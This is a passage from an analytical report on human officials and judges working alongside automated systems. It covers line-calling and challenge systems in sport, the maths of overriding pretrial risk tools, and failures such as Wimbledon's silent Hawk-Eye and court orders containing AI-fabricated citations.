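In Korea, where the machine calls every pitch, researchers found that famous batters lost an advantage they had enjoyed under human umpires, Popular Science reported. The machine's calls don't depend on a batter's reputation, so they could not favour stars, whatever the umpires thought. In America, by contrast, the gap narrowed in the umpires' own initial calls. Paulsen, who co-wrote the Korean study, still expects people to keep officiating because human judgement remains useful for more subjective decisions.

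### Whether officials try harder

If the threat of correction made officials more careful, they should improve most where their attention used to lapse. Tennis offers a way to check, because serves and rallies demand different kinds of attention. Serves are much faster, at an average of 150 km/h against 83 km/h, but a line judge knows when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. In a rally the ball could land near any line at any moment. Daniel Martin, one of the tennis study's authors, calls these "really different attentional problems" in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?*

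On rally shots within 100 mm of the line, the mistake rate fell by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, or about 17 per cent, though with a standard error of 1.2 points the fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. On serves within the same distance, the overall mistake rate did not change, but it fell by 1.7 points on serves that landed 20 to 100 mm from the line and rose by 7.3 points, from about 32 per cent, on serves within 20 mm.

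Extra care can explain why calls improved on rallies and easier serves, but not why they got worse on the closest serves. Officials were probably already watching those serves as hard as they could, and a fast ball a centimetre from the line may be too hard for anyone to see accurately. A new tendency to call balls "in" would therefore add mistakes, with no improvement in attention to offset them.

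Maryland Today's *Calling Attention to Umpires' Inattention* describes research led by the economist James Archsmith, who found that baseball umpires use up their attention during a game and save more of it for calls with higher stakes. If so, a challenge system could make umpires more accurate on calls that players are likely to dispute and less accurate on the rest. Neither the tennis data nor the 2026 baseball data show an overall loss of accuracy, but Archsmith's finding is a reason to examine unchallenged calls separately.

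### What happens when the machine does the judging

The clearest evidence that people can come to depend on a machine comes from minor-league games in which an automated system judged every pitch and the umpire announced the call he heard through an earpiece. The Florida State League used this system from 2021 and the Pacific Coast League from 2022. Umpires move between leagues, so some later had to call pitches unaided again. *Essays on Human Capital* (Cho, 2024) used more than 62,000 games to compare these umpires' accuracy before, during and after assistance with that of umpires who had never had it.

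These umpires' accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the machine. When they later worked without it, their accuracy was 2.0 points lower than before they had used it, roughly the gap between a median umpire and one in the bottom 5 per cent. The loss was 3.7 points on pitches that are harder to judge. More skilled umpires lost 4.7 points, while less skilled umpires lost 0.9, which could be chance.

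Umpires recovered slowly after a full season with the machine. They were 3.6 points below their old level in their first game back, 1.7 below by the middle of that season and about 1.0 below at its end. They also became more reluctant to call a ball when it would complete a walk.

Lack of practice could explain some of this, so Cho looked at minor-league umpires who had no season in 2020 because of the pandemic. They were only 0.8 points worse in their first month back than major-league umpires, who had worked a shortened season. A year of announcing the machine's calls apparently did more harm than a year without games. Cho suggests that advanced technology may have reduced the incentive to keep practising.

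There are other possible reasons for the apparent loss of skill. From July 2021, the league gave the machine a wider and shorter zone than the one umpires used unaided, so an umpire who kept calling the machine's zone when working unaided would seem to have become less accurate. In some ballparks, staff plotted pitches by hand. If they tended to agree with the umpire, an umpire who moved to a park with cameras would suddenly look worse. Few umpires also had much experience with the machine. Only 11 had worked more than ten assisted games in Florida in 2021, and 41 in the Pacific Coast League in 2022.

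Two further results make these doubts less serious. In 2023 both Triple-A leagues used the machine from Tuesday to Thursday and had umpires call pitches themselves from Friday to Sunday, partly to keep them ready to fill in at major-league games. Cameras tracked all the games, and the schedule made the number of assisted games an umpire worked close to random. Accuracy still fell, by 0.3 points after one assisted game, 1.2 after two in a row and 1.0 after three. Umpires who had worked with the machine also did worse at first base, where they judge whether a runner beats the throw and the strike zone plays no part. Teams asked for about 0.1 more video reviews a game there, an increase of 44 per cent. All of the extra reviews were of calls that officials then overturned.

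Cho's results do not show that challenges erode skill. Umpires under a challenge system still judge every pitch, and their precision in 2026 continued its earlier trend. Loss of skill matters most where a league expects people to take over after the machine has made the calls for a long time, for instance when the equipment breaks down.

### Football's late flags

Football's video protocol lets an assistant referee delay the offside flag when an attacker has a very clear chance, because video review can cancel a goal but cannot restore an attack that the whistle stopped. The same reasoning favors letting play continue after a close ball in tennis, since a missed "out" call can still be corrected.

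It is much less clear whether referees also hold back decisions they are supposed to make at once, such as a penalty, because a video assistant will tell them if they are wrong. Studies that Lee and colleagues cite found that video review reduced referees' bias towards the home team without removing it, but video could do this just by cancelling some of the home side's undeserved penalties, even if referees' own habits never changed. Because final decisions include these corrections, researchers would need to compare referees' first decisions on similar incidents before and after video arrived, with experienced referees grading each one without knowing which period it came from.

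Even that would be harder than in tennis, because spectators can't tell whether a referee who gives no penalty saw no foul, thought the contact too slight or is waiting for advice.

### Care, reliance and the more embarrassing mistake

Tennis officials made fewer mistakes during rallies and on serves that were not extremely close, which supports the explanation that they took more care. That explanation fits baseball less well, because umpires were already becoming more precise before 2026 and the challenge system did not noticeably speed that up.

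Reliance on the machine as a safety net best explains the behavior of Cho's umpires, who could stop judging pitches for months, but it is a poor general explanation of how officials respond to challenges. If officials had stopped trying, tennis mistakes would have risen on both sides of the line, and baseball umpires would have become less precise. A milder form of reliance is harder to rule out. An official can watch as closely as ever and still call a doubtful ball in, counting on the machine to correct the call if the ball was out and a player challenges it.

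The wish to avoid the more embarrassing mistake explains the direction in which tennis umpires' calls shifted, which neither greater care nor less effort would predict. Signs of embarrassment are easy to find. After C.B. Bucknor had a bad day behind the plate early in the 2026 season, the Boston manager Alex Cora said of the system, "It's out there. Everybody sees it", and recalled the umpire putting his head down after one challenge, according to Front Office Sports (2026). That does not show that the umpire's next call changed. In tennis, television viewers could see Hawk-Eye's verdict even before players could challenge calls. Challenges made the correction immediate, put it in front of the crowd and gave it consequences for the match.

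Tennis officials therefore probably leaned away from wrong "out" calls, the hardest mistake to repair, and paid somewhat more attention during rallies. It is still unclear whether they wanted to spare themselves an awkward ruling or protect the rally, because both motives favour calling the ball "in". A tournament that still uses challenges could investigate this by requiring a replay after every overturned "out" call. The chair umpire would then have no disputed judgement to make, although the rally would still be lost. If officials went back to calling more close balls out, that would show that avoiding the awkward ruling had been a large part of their motive.

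## How to tell whether an override improves decisions

A judge who rejects a machine's recommendation may be correcting a mistake or making one. To tell whether overrides improve decisions, a court has to count both kinds of override and decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

### The basic test

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question in 100 cases, and a person with final authority overrides it in 30. The machine's ruling stands in the other 70. Because there are only two possible answers, either the person or the machine is right in each override. If the person is right in 12, the overrides correct 12 machine errors and introduce 18 new ones, so the final rulings contain six more mistakes than the machine would have made alone.

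Let *r* be the share of cases the person overrides and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. Right overrides add *rq* to the machine's accuracy and wrong ones take away *r*(1 − *q*), so the change is

*rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *r*(2*q* − 1).

If *r* is 30 per cent and *q* is 40 per cent, accuracy changes by 0.30 × (0.80 − 1) = −0.06, a loss of 6 percentage points. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

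The machine's accuracy limits *q*, even though it does not appear in the formula, because nobody can correct more mistakes than the machine makes. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, at most 10 of the 30 overrides can be right, so overriding lowers accuracy by at least 10 points. Anyone who overrides a machine more than twice as often as it errs makes the rulings less accurate. A league with good test data could check for this without examining individual overrides. Courts seldom can, because they rarely know how often their tools are wrong.

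An estimate of *q* based on few overrides is unreliable. If 12 of 30 overrides were right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60 per cent, so a court could not yet conclude that its judge was doing harm. If 120 of 300 were right, the plausible range would narrow to about 35 to 46 per cent, all of it below half.

The formula also works only for questions with two possible answers. If a machine proposes two years in prison, the judge imposes four, and the right sentence was three, both were wrong, and a court would have to measure how far off each one was.

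### When one mistake is worse than the other

The harm of jailing someone who would have come to court, *D*, differs from the harm of a missed court date after release, *M*. The value of an override therefore depends on whether it changes release to detention or the reverse.

| Override | If right | If wrong | Worth making on average when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release against advice to detain | Saves *D* | Costs *M* | *q* > *M*/(*D* + *M*) |
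| Detain against advice to release | Saves *M* | Costs *D* | *q* > *D*/(*D* + *M*) |

Suppose the same 30 overrides, 12 of them right, were all decisions to release. If a needless detention (*D*) and a missed court date (*M*) are equally harmful, the overrides do a net harm of 6*M*. If a needless detention is twice as harmful, the 12 right overrides prevent 24*M* of harm and the 18 wrong ones cause 18*M*, a net benefit of 6*M*. The overrides become beneficial once *D* is more than 1.5 times *M*, even though the judge's accuracy has not changed. If all 30 had been decisions to detain, doubling *D* would have raised the net harm from 6*M* to 24*M*.

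A court should therefore keep separate counts for each direction. If *r*₁ and *q*₁ describe overrides to release, and *r*₂ and *q*₂ describe overrides to detain, the average benefit per case is

*r*₁[*q*₁*D* − (1 − *q*₁)*M*] + *r*₂[*q*₂*M* − (1 − *q*₂)*D*].

When *D* and *M* both equal 1, this reduces to *r*(2*q* − 1).

In court, *q* can be hard to estimate. In the Dane County data, the judge and the tool disagreed in 516 hearings, and the outcome is missing for the 159 in which the judge set cash bail. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 70 per cent of the defendants in the other 357 stayed out of trouble. The judge would then have been right in 48 per cent of the disagreements if all 159 cash bail decisions were needless, and in 79 per cent if none were, so the basic test could give either result.

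Weighing the mistakes unequally can settle such a case. In Dane County, the comparison favoured the judge over the tool alone once needless cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a failure to prevent a new arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from a hundredth to a hundred, and the tool alone was not clearly better at any ratio. The result was ambiguous for women and for white defendants.

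Their scoring has a limitation, which they acknowledge. They count cash bail as the right decision whenever the defendant would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even though some of these defendants pay the bail, go home and are arrested anyway.

*D* and *M* cannot be determined by counting past cases. A court has to choose them, and treating them as equal is also a choice. Criminal law has long made similar choices. Almog and colleagues cite *In re Winship*, a 1970 US Supreme Court case in which Justice Harlan connected the standard of proof to the relative harm of convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one.

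### When a person can improve on the machine

A person who overrides a machine at random will be right only as often as the machine is wrong, which is one override in five if the machine is 80 per cent accurate. To be right more than half the time, the person has to pick out cases in which the machine is unusually likely to be mistaken.

A person who has information the tool lacks can improve on its decisions if they override it selectively. Suppose a judge overrides a tool in 30 of 100 cases. In 10 of them she relies on something in the police report that the tool doesn't use, and 7 of those overrides are right. In the other 20 she relies on the defendant's manner, and 5 are right. Together, the 12 right and 18 wrong overrides lower her accuracy by 6 points compared with following the tool. If she had made only the 10 overrides based on the police report, her accuracy would have been 4 points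 higher than the tool's.

People seem to find this kind of restraint difficult. Among the research that Almog and colleagues cite, a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people may not sufficiently adjust the weight they give to advice when the value of their own information changes. An earlier study of hiring found that managers' departures from a test's recommendations may reflect bias rather than private information.

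The person also needs the time to look for a mistake and the freedom to act on it. In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and they either confirm or change its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reporting that they disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, overrides could raise or lower the accuracy of yes-or-no rulings by at most 3.2 percentage points, however good the officials were.

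Agudo and colleagues find the low override rate worrying because only 18 per cent of the prisoners rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Officials may still have had good reason to confirm those ratings, because a high-risk rating means only that a prisoner is more likely to reoffend than others, not that he or she probably will. But a check that almost never changes anything adds little protection, whether officials sincerely agree with the system or lack the time to question it.

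### What experiments on human and machine teams have found

Experiments in other fields help show how often these conditions hold. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements tested, a person made the final decision after receiving a machine's input. The researchers measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

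People working with a machine did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or the machine alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination did better than both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of those experiments show the pattern in plainer numbers.

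| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task the final answers were 4 points less accurate than the machine's, so by the formula more than half of the overrides must have been wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust a machine. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments differed in many other ways too. It still matters for courts, because the judges who most need a tool's help may be the worst at deciding when to reject it.

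Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same for generative AI in a newer analysis of 420 papers, reported in *AutoAnalysis*. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes the pattern more credible. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which may matter for courts that use AI to organise files but not to propose rulings. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it does not cover tools like the PSA.

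Neither analysis proves that judges should stop overriding the machine. Judges often have information that the machine lacks, but participants in many of these experiments did not.

Advice from a machine can improve a person's decisions even when the person's overrides make the machine's decisions worse. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) re-analysed ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest, and their figures show how both can happen. On average, the machine correctly contradicted the person's own view in about 21 cases out of 100 and wrongly contradicted it in about 13. People adopted the right advice 34 per cent of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80 per cent of the time.

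| Per 100 cases | Person followed the machine | Person overrode the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Machine wrong | 2.6 | 10.4 |

Following the machine corrected 7.1 of the person's mistakes and introduced 2.6 new ones, a gain of 4.5 points over the person alone. Overriding it corrected 10.4 of the machine's mistakes and introduced 13.9 new ones, a loss of 3.5 points compared with the machine alone. In the formula, *r* was about 24 per cent and *q* about 43 per cent. These totals are rough, because they combine averages from very different tasks, but they show why evaluators need to state whether they are comparing with the person alone or the machine alone, since the same results can truthfully be reported as a gain or a loss.

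### What machine review is worth

Under machine review, the machine overrides the person, so the same formula would seem to apply with the roles reversed. If the tracking were always right, every overturn would remove a mistake, and the benefit would equal the number of overturns, provided that review didn't change the officials' initial calls.

Almog and colleagues measure the effect of Hawk-Eye review on officials' calls in tennis, using balls that landed within 100 mm of a line and treating Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth. For each kind of mistake, let *E*⁰ be the share of calls officials got wrong without review, *E*¹ the share they got wrong initially with review, and *η* the fraction of those initial mistakes that challenges corrected. The value of *η* depends on the players as well as the cameras, because a mistake nobody challenges stays uncorrected.

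One calculation assumes that review doesn't change how officials make calls. It applies the corrections to the mistakes they made before review was introduced, leaving (1 − *η*)*E*⁰. The other applies them to the calls officials actually made under review, leaving (1 − *η*)*E*¹.

| Per 100 close calls | Wrong "in" | Wrong "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
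| Remaining if behaviour had stayed fixed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Initial mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
| Remaining with the observed calls | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

A prediction that holds officials' behaviour fixed gives more corrections, 3.68 instead of 3.45, but also more remaining errors, 10.20 instead of 9.02. Officials made fewer mistakes once players could challenge them, so there was less to correct. Some totals differ in the last digit because of rounding.

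To turn these counts into a decision about buying the system, the researchers used a reported charge of up to $50,000 for one court for one week in 2007. They assumed 25 matches in the week with 25 close calls each, which makes 625 calls at $80 apiece. The break-even loss is the amount that a mistake must cost the tournament before the system pays for itself. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, and correcting one costs nothing, it is

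$80 / 0.0368 ≈ $2,174 with behaviour held fixed, and

$80 / 0.0486 ≈ $1,645 with the observed calls,

where 0.0368 and 0.0486 are the numbers of mistakes removed per call. Including the officials' response makes the system look like a better purchase.

The result reverses if a wrong "in" call costs ten times as much as a wrong "out" call. Because officials tend to call close balls "in", they make 0.39 more wrong "in" calls per 100 than the fixed calculation predicts, and 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls. At ten to one, the extra wrong "in" calls outweigh the reduction in wrong "out" calls, so accounting for this tendency raises the break-even loss for a wrong "out" call from $386 to $435. An organisation that put that loss at $400 would buy the system under the fixed calculation but reject it after accounting for the tendency. The two calculations agree when a wrong "in" call costs about four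 times as much as a wrong "out" call (1.57 / 0.39).

The ten-to-one ratio is only an illustration. In tennis the difference may well be reversed, because a wrong "out" call stops a rally that nobody can restart. Even a corrected call therefore causes some loss. If that loss were as large as the loss from leaving the mistake alone, the fixed calculation would give review no value. The calculation based on observed calls would still give it some, with a break-even loss of about $5,650, because officials made fewer initial mistakes.

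The precise dollar figures make the equal-cost result look more certain than it is. The calculation uses raw counts, and the overall improvement in officials' accuracy was not statistically clear after adjustment, so it is more useful as a method than as an estimate of what tennis gained.

A league or court can make the same error as in the fixed calculation by working out which of last year's decisions a new system would have changed and counting those as the benefit. A trial avoids this error because it records what people do when they know the system is there.

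### Showing the advice first or second

A court that uses advisory rulings has to decide when the judge sees them. If the judge sees the advice first, it can act as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little even when the evidence supports a different conclusion.

Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people recruited online in Spain to judge three criminal cases. In each case, the witness statements all pointed the same way. Participants also received assessments from a supposed AI system, which was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. About half saw the system's assessment before judging each case, and the others judged first. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

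The evidence in each case was one-sided, so the system's error should have been easy to notice. Judges with harder cases might be influenced more, but judges also have training that these participants lacked. The experiment was designed to study wrong advice, so it can't show what people lose by seeing correct advice late. In an experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted missed court dates and new arrests with a tool that was sometimes wrong. They were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the tool's answer.

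Asking for the judgement first has drawbacks too. Someone who has just committed to an answer may defend it, which could partly explain why people in Berger and colleagues' data adopted correct advice only a third of the time. Those data mix several ways of giving advice, so they don't isolate the effect of order. The judge must also decide twice. In a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, a judge might enter the first answer carelessly, making the record of it of little use.

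Berger and colleagues propose that a person and a machine decide separately, without the person seeing the machine's advice. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the machine's answer either, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by recombining decisions from the ten data sets. In every set, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The tie-breaker sided with the machine in 71 per cent of disagreements where the machine was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. Using the same averages as before, the final accuracy is about 77 per cent, roughly level with the machine alone.

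The arrangement needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the unseen recommendation in 30 per cent of hearings, and a second judge would have had to decide those. That seems impractical for bail, but it might suit disputes decided on documents, where the second person could read the file at another time. The arrangement also depends on people being good at the task. In a further comparison, where the machine explained its advice, the tie-break did worse in some tests on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance.

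Asking for the judge's view before showing the machine's advice is probably the better default where time allows, because it gives some protection against wrong advice and shows how the advice changed the decision. A court unsure whether the extra time is worthwhile could choose the order at random for each case, then compare how long the decisions took and how they turned out. This choice doesn't arise in sports with challenges, because the official always makes the first call.

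### What courts and leagues should record

To run these tests, a court or league needs five pieces of information about each case.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The human's view before seeing the machine's | Separating deference from agreement |
| The machine ruling | Calculating *r* |
| The final ruling | Seeing who prevailed |
| The reason for the final ruling | Finding which kinds of override work |
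| The outcome, where anyone can observe it | Calculating *q* |

In the laboratory experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction, saw the AI's advice and then made a final prediction, so the researchers could calculate how much each person relied on the advice. Participants also rated their confidence before and after seeing it. A court could ask judges to do the same, because advice that leaves a ruling unchanged may still make a judge more or less sure of it.

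The record should cover every case, including those where the judge agreed with the machine. If judges give reasons only for overrides, nobody can compare the reasons behind good and bad decisions to follow the machine. When a judge detains someone, the outcome field should be left blank, not counted as a success. A league should record calls that nobody challenged and check a sample of the system's tracking against an independent measurement, because the system's errors can't be detected from its own output.

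Even a careful record can miss overrides that happen before the judge sees the score. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work on pretrial cases in the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers in Virginia can formally override the state tool's recommendation if they give the court a written justification. But many interviewees also described changing a tool's inputs or outputs, sometimes without leaving any trace.

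One of the tool's risk factors is employment, which the officers' training defines as at least 20 hours of work a week or caring for someone. One officer thought the important thing was how a person spent their time, whether or not the work was officially declared. Two officers who read the rule differently could give the same defendant different scores. The court's file would then contain a machine ruling that was partly one officer's judgement, and if the judge agreed with it, the case would count as having no override. Riley's interviews don't show how often this happens, but a court could find out by recording each input, who entered it and any later change.

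Missing scores need an explanation too. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and some pretrial officers suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had refused it. Judges may treat the missing score as a sign that the defendant was uncooperative.

Almog and colleagues point out that estimating the margin of error requires separate counts for each tournament, not just totals, because calls from the same event may not be independent. Each entry should therefore identify the match or hearing and the official or judge. The tennis records do not identify the official.

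People may behave differently when others can see how much they rely on a machine. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see their reliance on it. A judge who knows that a superior will read her first answer may be reluctant to change it, even when the machine gives good advice. Courts could reduce this pressure by giving researchers code numbers instead of judges' names and keeping the first answers out of performance reviews.

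## When the human check fails, and who answers for it

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning her service game at 4–4 in the first set on Wimbledon's Centre Court. Her opponent, Sonay Kartal, hit a ball well past the baseline. A recorded voice should have called it out, but there was no call because someone had switched off the ball tracking by mistake. The system was off for three points before anyone noticed, according to *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025).

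The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play and telephoned the line-calling team. Both players waited for about a minute while replays showed that the ball had landed well out (TNT Sports, 2025). Helwerth then ordered them to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost it and then the game, but won the set and the match. She said afterwards that Helwerth had told her he thought the ball was out.

Helwerth had the authority to call the ball himself. Sally Bolton, chief executive of the All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, said he had done so on the previous two points and assumed he had not seen this one properly. Front Office Sports quoted a critic who found it "mind-boggling" that he could not call a ball that landed right in front of him. Kartal thought he had handled it fairly.

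The club's account changed within a day. It first blamed an operator and said the umpire had "followed the established process", according to The Washington Times (2025). A second statement, quoted by the Canadian broadcaster TSN, said operators had switched off the system on part of the server's side of the court for one game. By Monday, Bolton was also blaming Helwerth and two officials who should have told him the system was down. She would not say who had switched it off. Organisers left Helwerth off that day's schedule, according to The Independent's *Umpire given a rest*, though this was not necessarily a punishment.

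The club apologised to both players and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand. This prevented a repeat of that mistake, but two days later the system made a different one. In a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, it treated one of Fritz's rally shots as a serve and called a fault, according to theScore's *Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system malfunctions in quarterfinal*. Fritz had started his service motion while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the net, which caused the error. The umpire stopped play and soon ordered a replay. She could tell at once that something was wrong because a "fault" call makes no sense in the middle of a rally, whereas Helwerth had only the system's silence to go on.

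### The wrong microphone

In December 2025, an operator's mistake misled a cricket umpire who was reviewing the evidence. Australia were playing England in Adelaide in the third Test of the Ashes. England thought Australia's Alex Carey had touched the ball with his bat before the wicketkeeper caught it, which would have put him out. The on-field umpire ruled him not out, and England asked for a review.

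The television umpire, Chris Gaffaney, used Snicko, which matches sound from a stump microphone with video of the ball. It showed a large spike in sound before the ball reached the bat, so he let the decision stand. Carey later said he thought he had hit it. Snicko's owner, BBG Sports, accepted full responsibility and concluded that its operator must have selected the microphone at the wrong end of the pitch, according to Sky Sports' *Snicko operator admits mistake led to incorrect Alex Carey not out decision*.

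Gaffaney could overturn the call only if the evidence made him certain. Michael Atherton, a Sky commentator, argued that Gaffaney therefore gave the only decision he could. That seems right for the evidence he had. But a sound so far out of sync with the pictures was also a sign that the equipment might be faulty. A rule that let him stop and have the equipment checked would have been more useful than a lower standard of proof.

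A smaller mismatch had already caused trouble in the first Test, when officials gave England's Jamie Smith out even though the spike did not line up with the ball passing the bat. They explained that sound and pictures could be up to two frames apart. Players had now seen officials excuse one mismatch and rely on another in the same series.

### Court orders that nobody had checked

Courts had a different problem in 2025, when unchecked text went out under judges' names. On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order misquoted the law, named parties who were not in the case and cited sworn statements by people who appeared nowhere in it. Senator Chuck Grassley listed these errors in a speech that the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally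 Regulate AI Use*.

In a letter, Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that an early draft had gone onto the court's public record without the usual review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". Neals (2025) gave a similar account of his June opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. He said a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his policy, and an unreviewed draft had gone out. In a letter asking Neals to explain, Grassley (2025) listed the company's complaints about the opinion, including wrong outcomes for cited cases and quotations that the company's lawyers said it had never made.

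Both judges had full authority over their drafts and far more time than an umpire, but lawyers for the losing side had to point out the errors. Wingate's order stood for three days. The CorMedix lawyers wrote to Neals 22 days after his opinion appeared. He withdrew the opinion and reached the same result in a corrected version in late August, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

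Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached to the final one. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review process. People who want courts to embrace the technology criticized the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The ban is also the weaker of his two remedies, because the intern had already broken an unwritten one. Reading the draft before releasing it would have caught the errors whether or not anyone had used AI.

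Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that a San Diego court commissioner approved an order with invented citations in a dog custody dispute. An appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases and warned judges to verify the authorities in an order before signing it.

### The conviction that a court annulled and another restored

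In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The defence had objected to the two main pieces of evidence, which were security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of it with the defendant and his car. A stray line in Spanish appeared just above the part of the judgment that rejected these objections: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

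In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel noticed the stray line while considering the defence's objections and annulled the conviction on their own initiative. Provincial rules require human control of AI tools, and the appeal judges concluded that the trial judge had not checked the text properly because he signed it with that line still in it. He had not disclosed that he used AI or what he had asked it to do, so nobody could tell how much of the decision he had delegated. The appeal judges added that without the line they would never have found out that he used AI.

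The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, a ruling that many accounts of the case leave out. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons in a judgment, not how the judge arrived at them. The judge who signs a judgment is responsible for all of it. Breaking the AI rules is a breach of duty, but it voids a judgment only if it substantially harms a constitutional right or causes a party concrete harm.

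The ruling has practical advantages. The defendant can challenge bad reasons directly, and if the reasons are good, a new trial would put the victims through the case again for little benefit. When the reversal came, nine months after the conviction, the defence was still waiting for an answer to its original grounds of appeal, which the highest court sent to a new panel.

Fluent reasons no longer show that a judge has thought about the case. The highest court insisted that human control must be real and must come before the ruling, but it also held that the judge need not reveal what materials he used. That makes the duty hard to enforce unless someone makes another copying mistake. Before the reversal, the same court had opened an ethics investigation of the judge, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*. Courts could help such investigations by keeping confidential records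 of judges' exchanges with AI tools, without making every breach a reason to annul a ruling.

### A wrong answer in a risk assessment

In 2016, a parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, partly because of his COMPAS score, although he had a very good record of rehabilitation. He found that prison staff had answered one of the tool's questions wrongly. Because the company kept its formula secret, he could not show the board how much the mistake had affected his score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler brought the case to wider attention in 2017, the year he won parole.

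The board members could set the score aside, and they had his prison record in front of them. They were in a better position than Gaffaney, who had little to compare with Snicko's output. But the error was a single answer on a form. Finding it required knowing the facts and having a reason to check every line, and only the prisoner had both.

### Faults that recur

Wimbledon's Hawk-Eye system makes no sound when a ball lands in, according to The Next Web's *British-built Hawk-Eye software goes dark during Wimbledon match* (2025). It is also silent when switched off, so silence could mean that the ball was in or that the system made no ruling. A light beside the umpire's chair that goes out whenever tracking stops would let the umpire distinguish the two.

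People can also be reassured by the absence of a warning when they have the evidence in front of them. 2 Hare Court (2025), a barristers' chambers, describes a 2004 trial in which specialists reading mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while those without prompts found 68 per cent. The gap was largest when the computer had missed the cancer, apparently because many doctors assumed that an image without a prompt was clear. A judge could make the same mistake when a citation checker raises no warning.

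Feng Li, a business-school professor, blamed Wimbledon's problem partly on the lack of a human fallback in Armstrong's (2025) article for City St George's, University of London. The tournament had kept 80 former line judges as court assistants, but they had no power to make calls. Li's criticism is only partly right, because the umpire, Helwerth, could make calls, but nobody told him that he needed to take over. Gaelic games had a more practical fallback in 2022. When officials suspended Hawk-Eye after it wrongly disallowed a clear point for Galway in an All-Ireland semi-final, umpires by the goalposts could still judge the scores.

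A fallback also needs an official who is ready to use it. Cho found that baseball umpires who had spent a season announcing a machine's calls were less accurate when they went back to making their own. Being out of practice may not explain Helwerth's decision, since he had just called two points himself. He may have been reluctant to decide a game on a ball everyone expected the machine to call.

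In several of these cases, the person with final authority depended on someone else to choose the evidence. At the 2024 US Open, a chair umpire wrongly allowed an illegal shot in a match between Anna Kalinskaya and Beatriz Haddad Maia. The video review official had not shown the umpire the relevant replay, which later appeared on television, according to ABC News' *A wrong replay at the US Open*. A second review adds little protection if the same operator's mistake affects both.

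In each of the court cases, an order could also go out without anyone having read it properly. Making judges responsible for whatever they sign gives them a reason to read it, but doesn't show that they did. Wingate's second reader is a better safeguard because someone other than the drafter has to act before the order reaches the judge.

### Who can be held responsible

Several people and organisations had a part in each failure, and the law or the rules protect most of them in some way.

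| Who | Possible consequences | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Sports official | Lost assignments, public criticism | The result usually stands |
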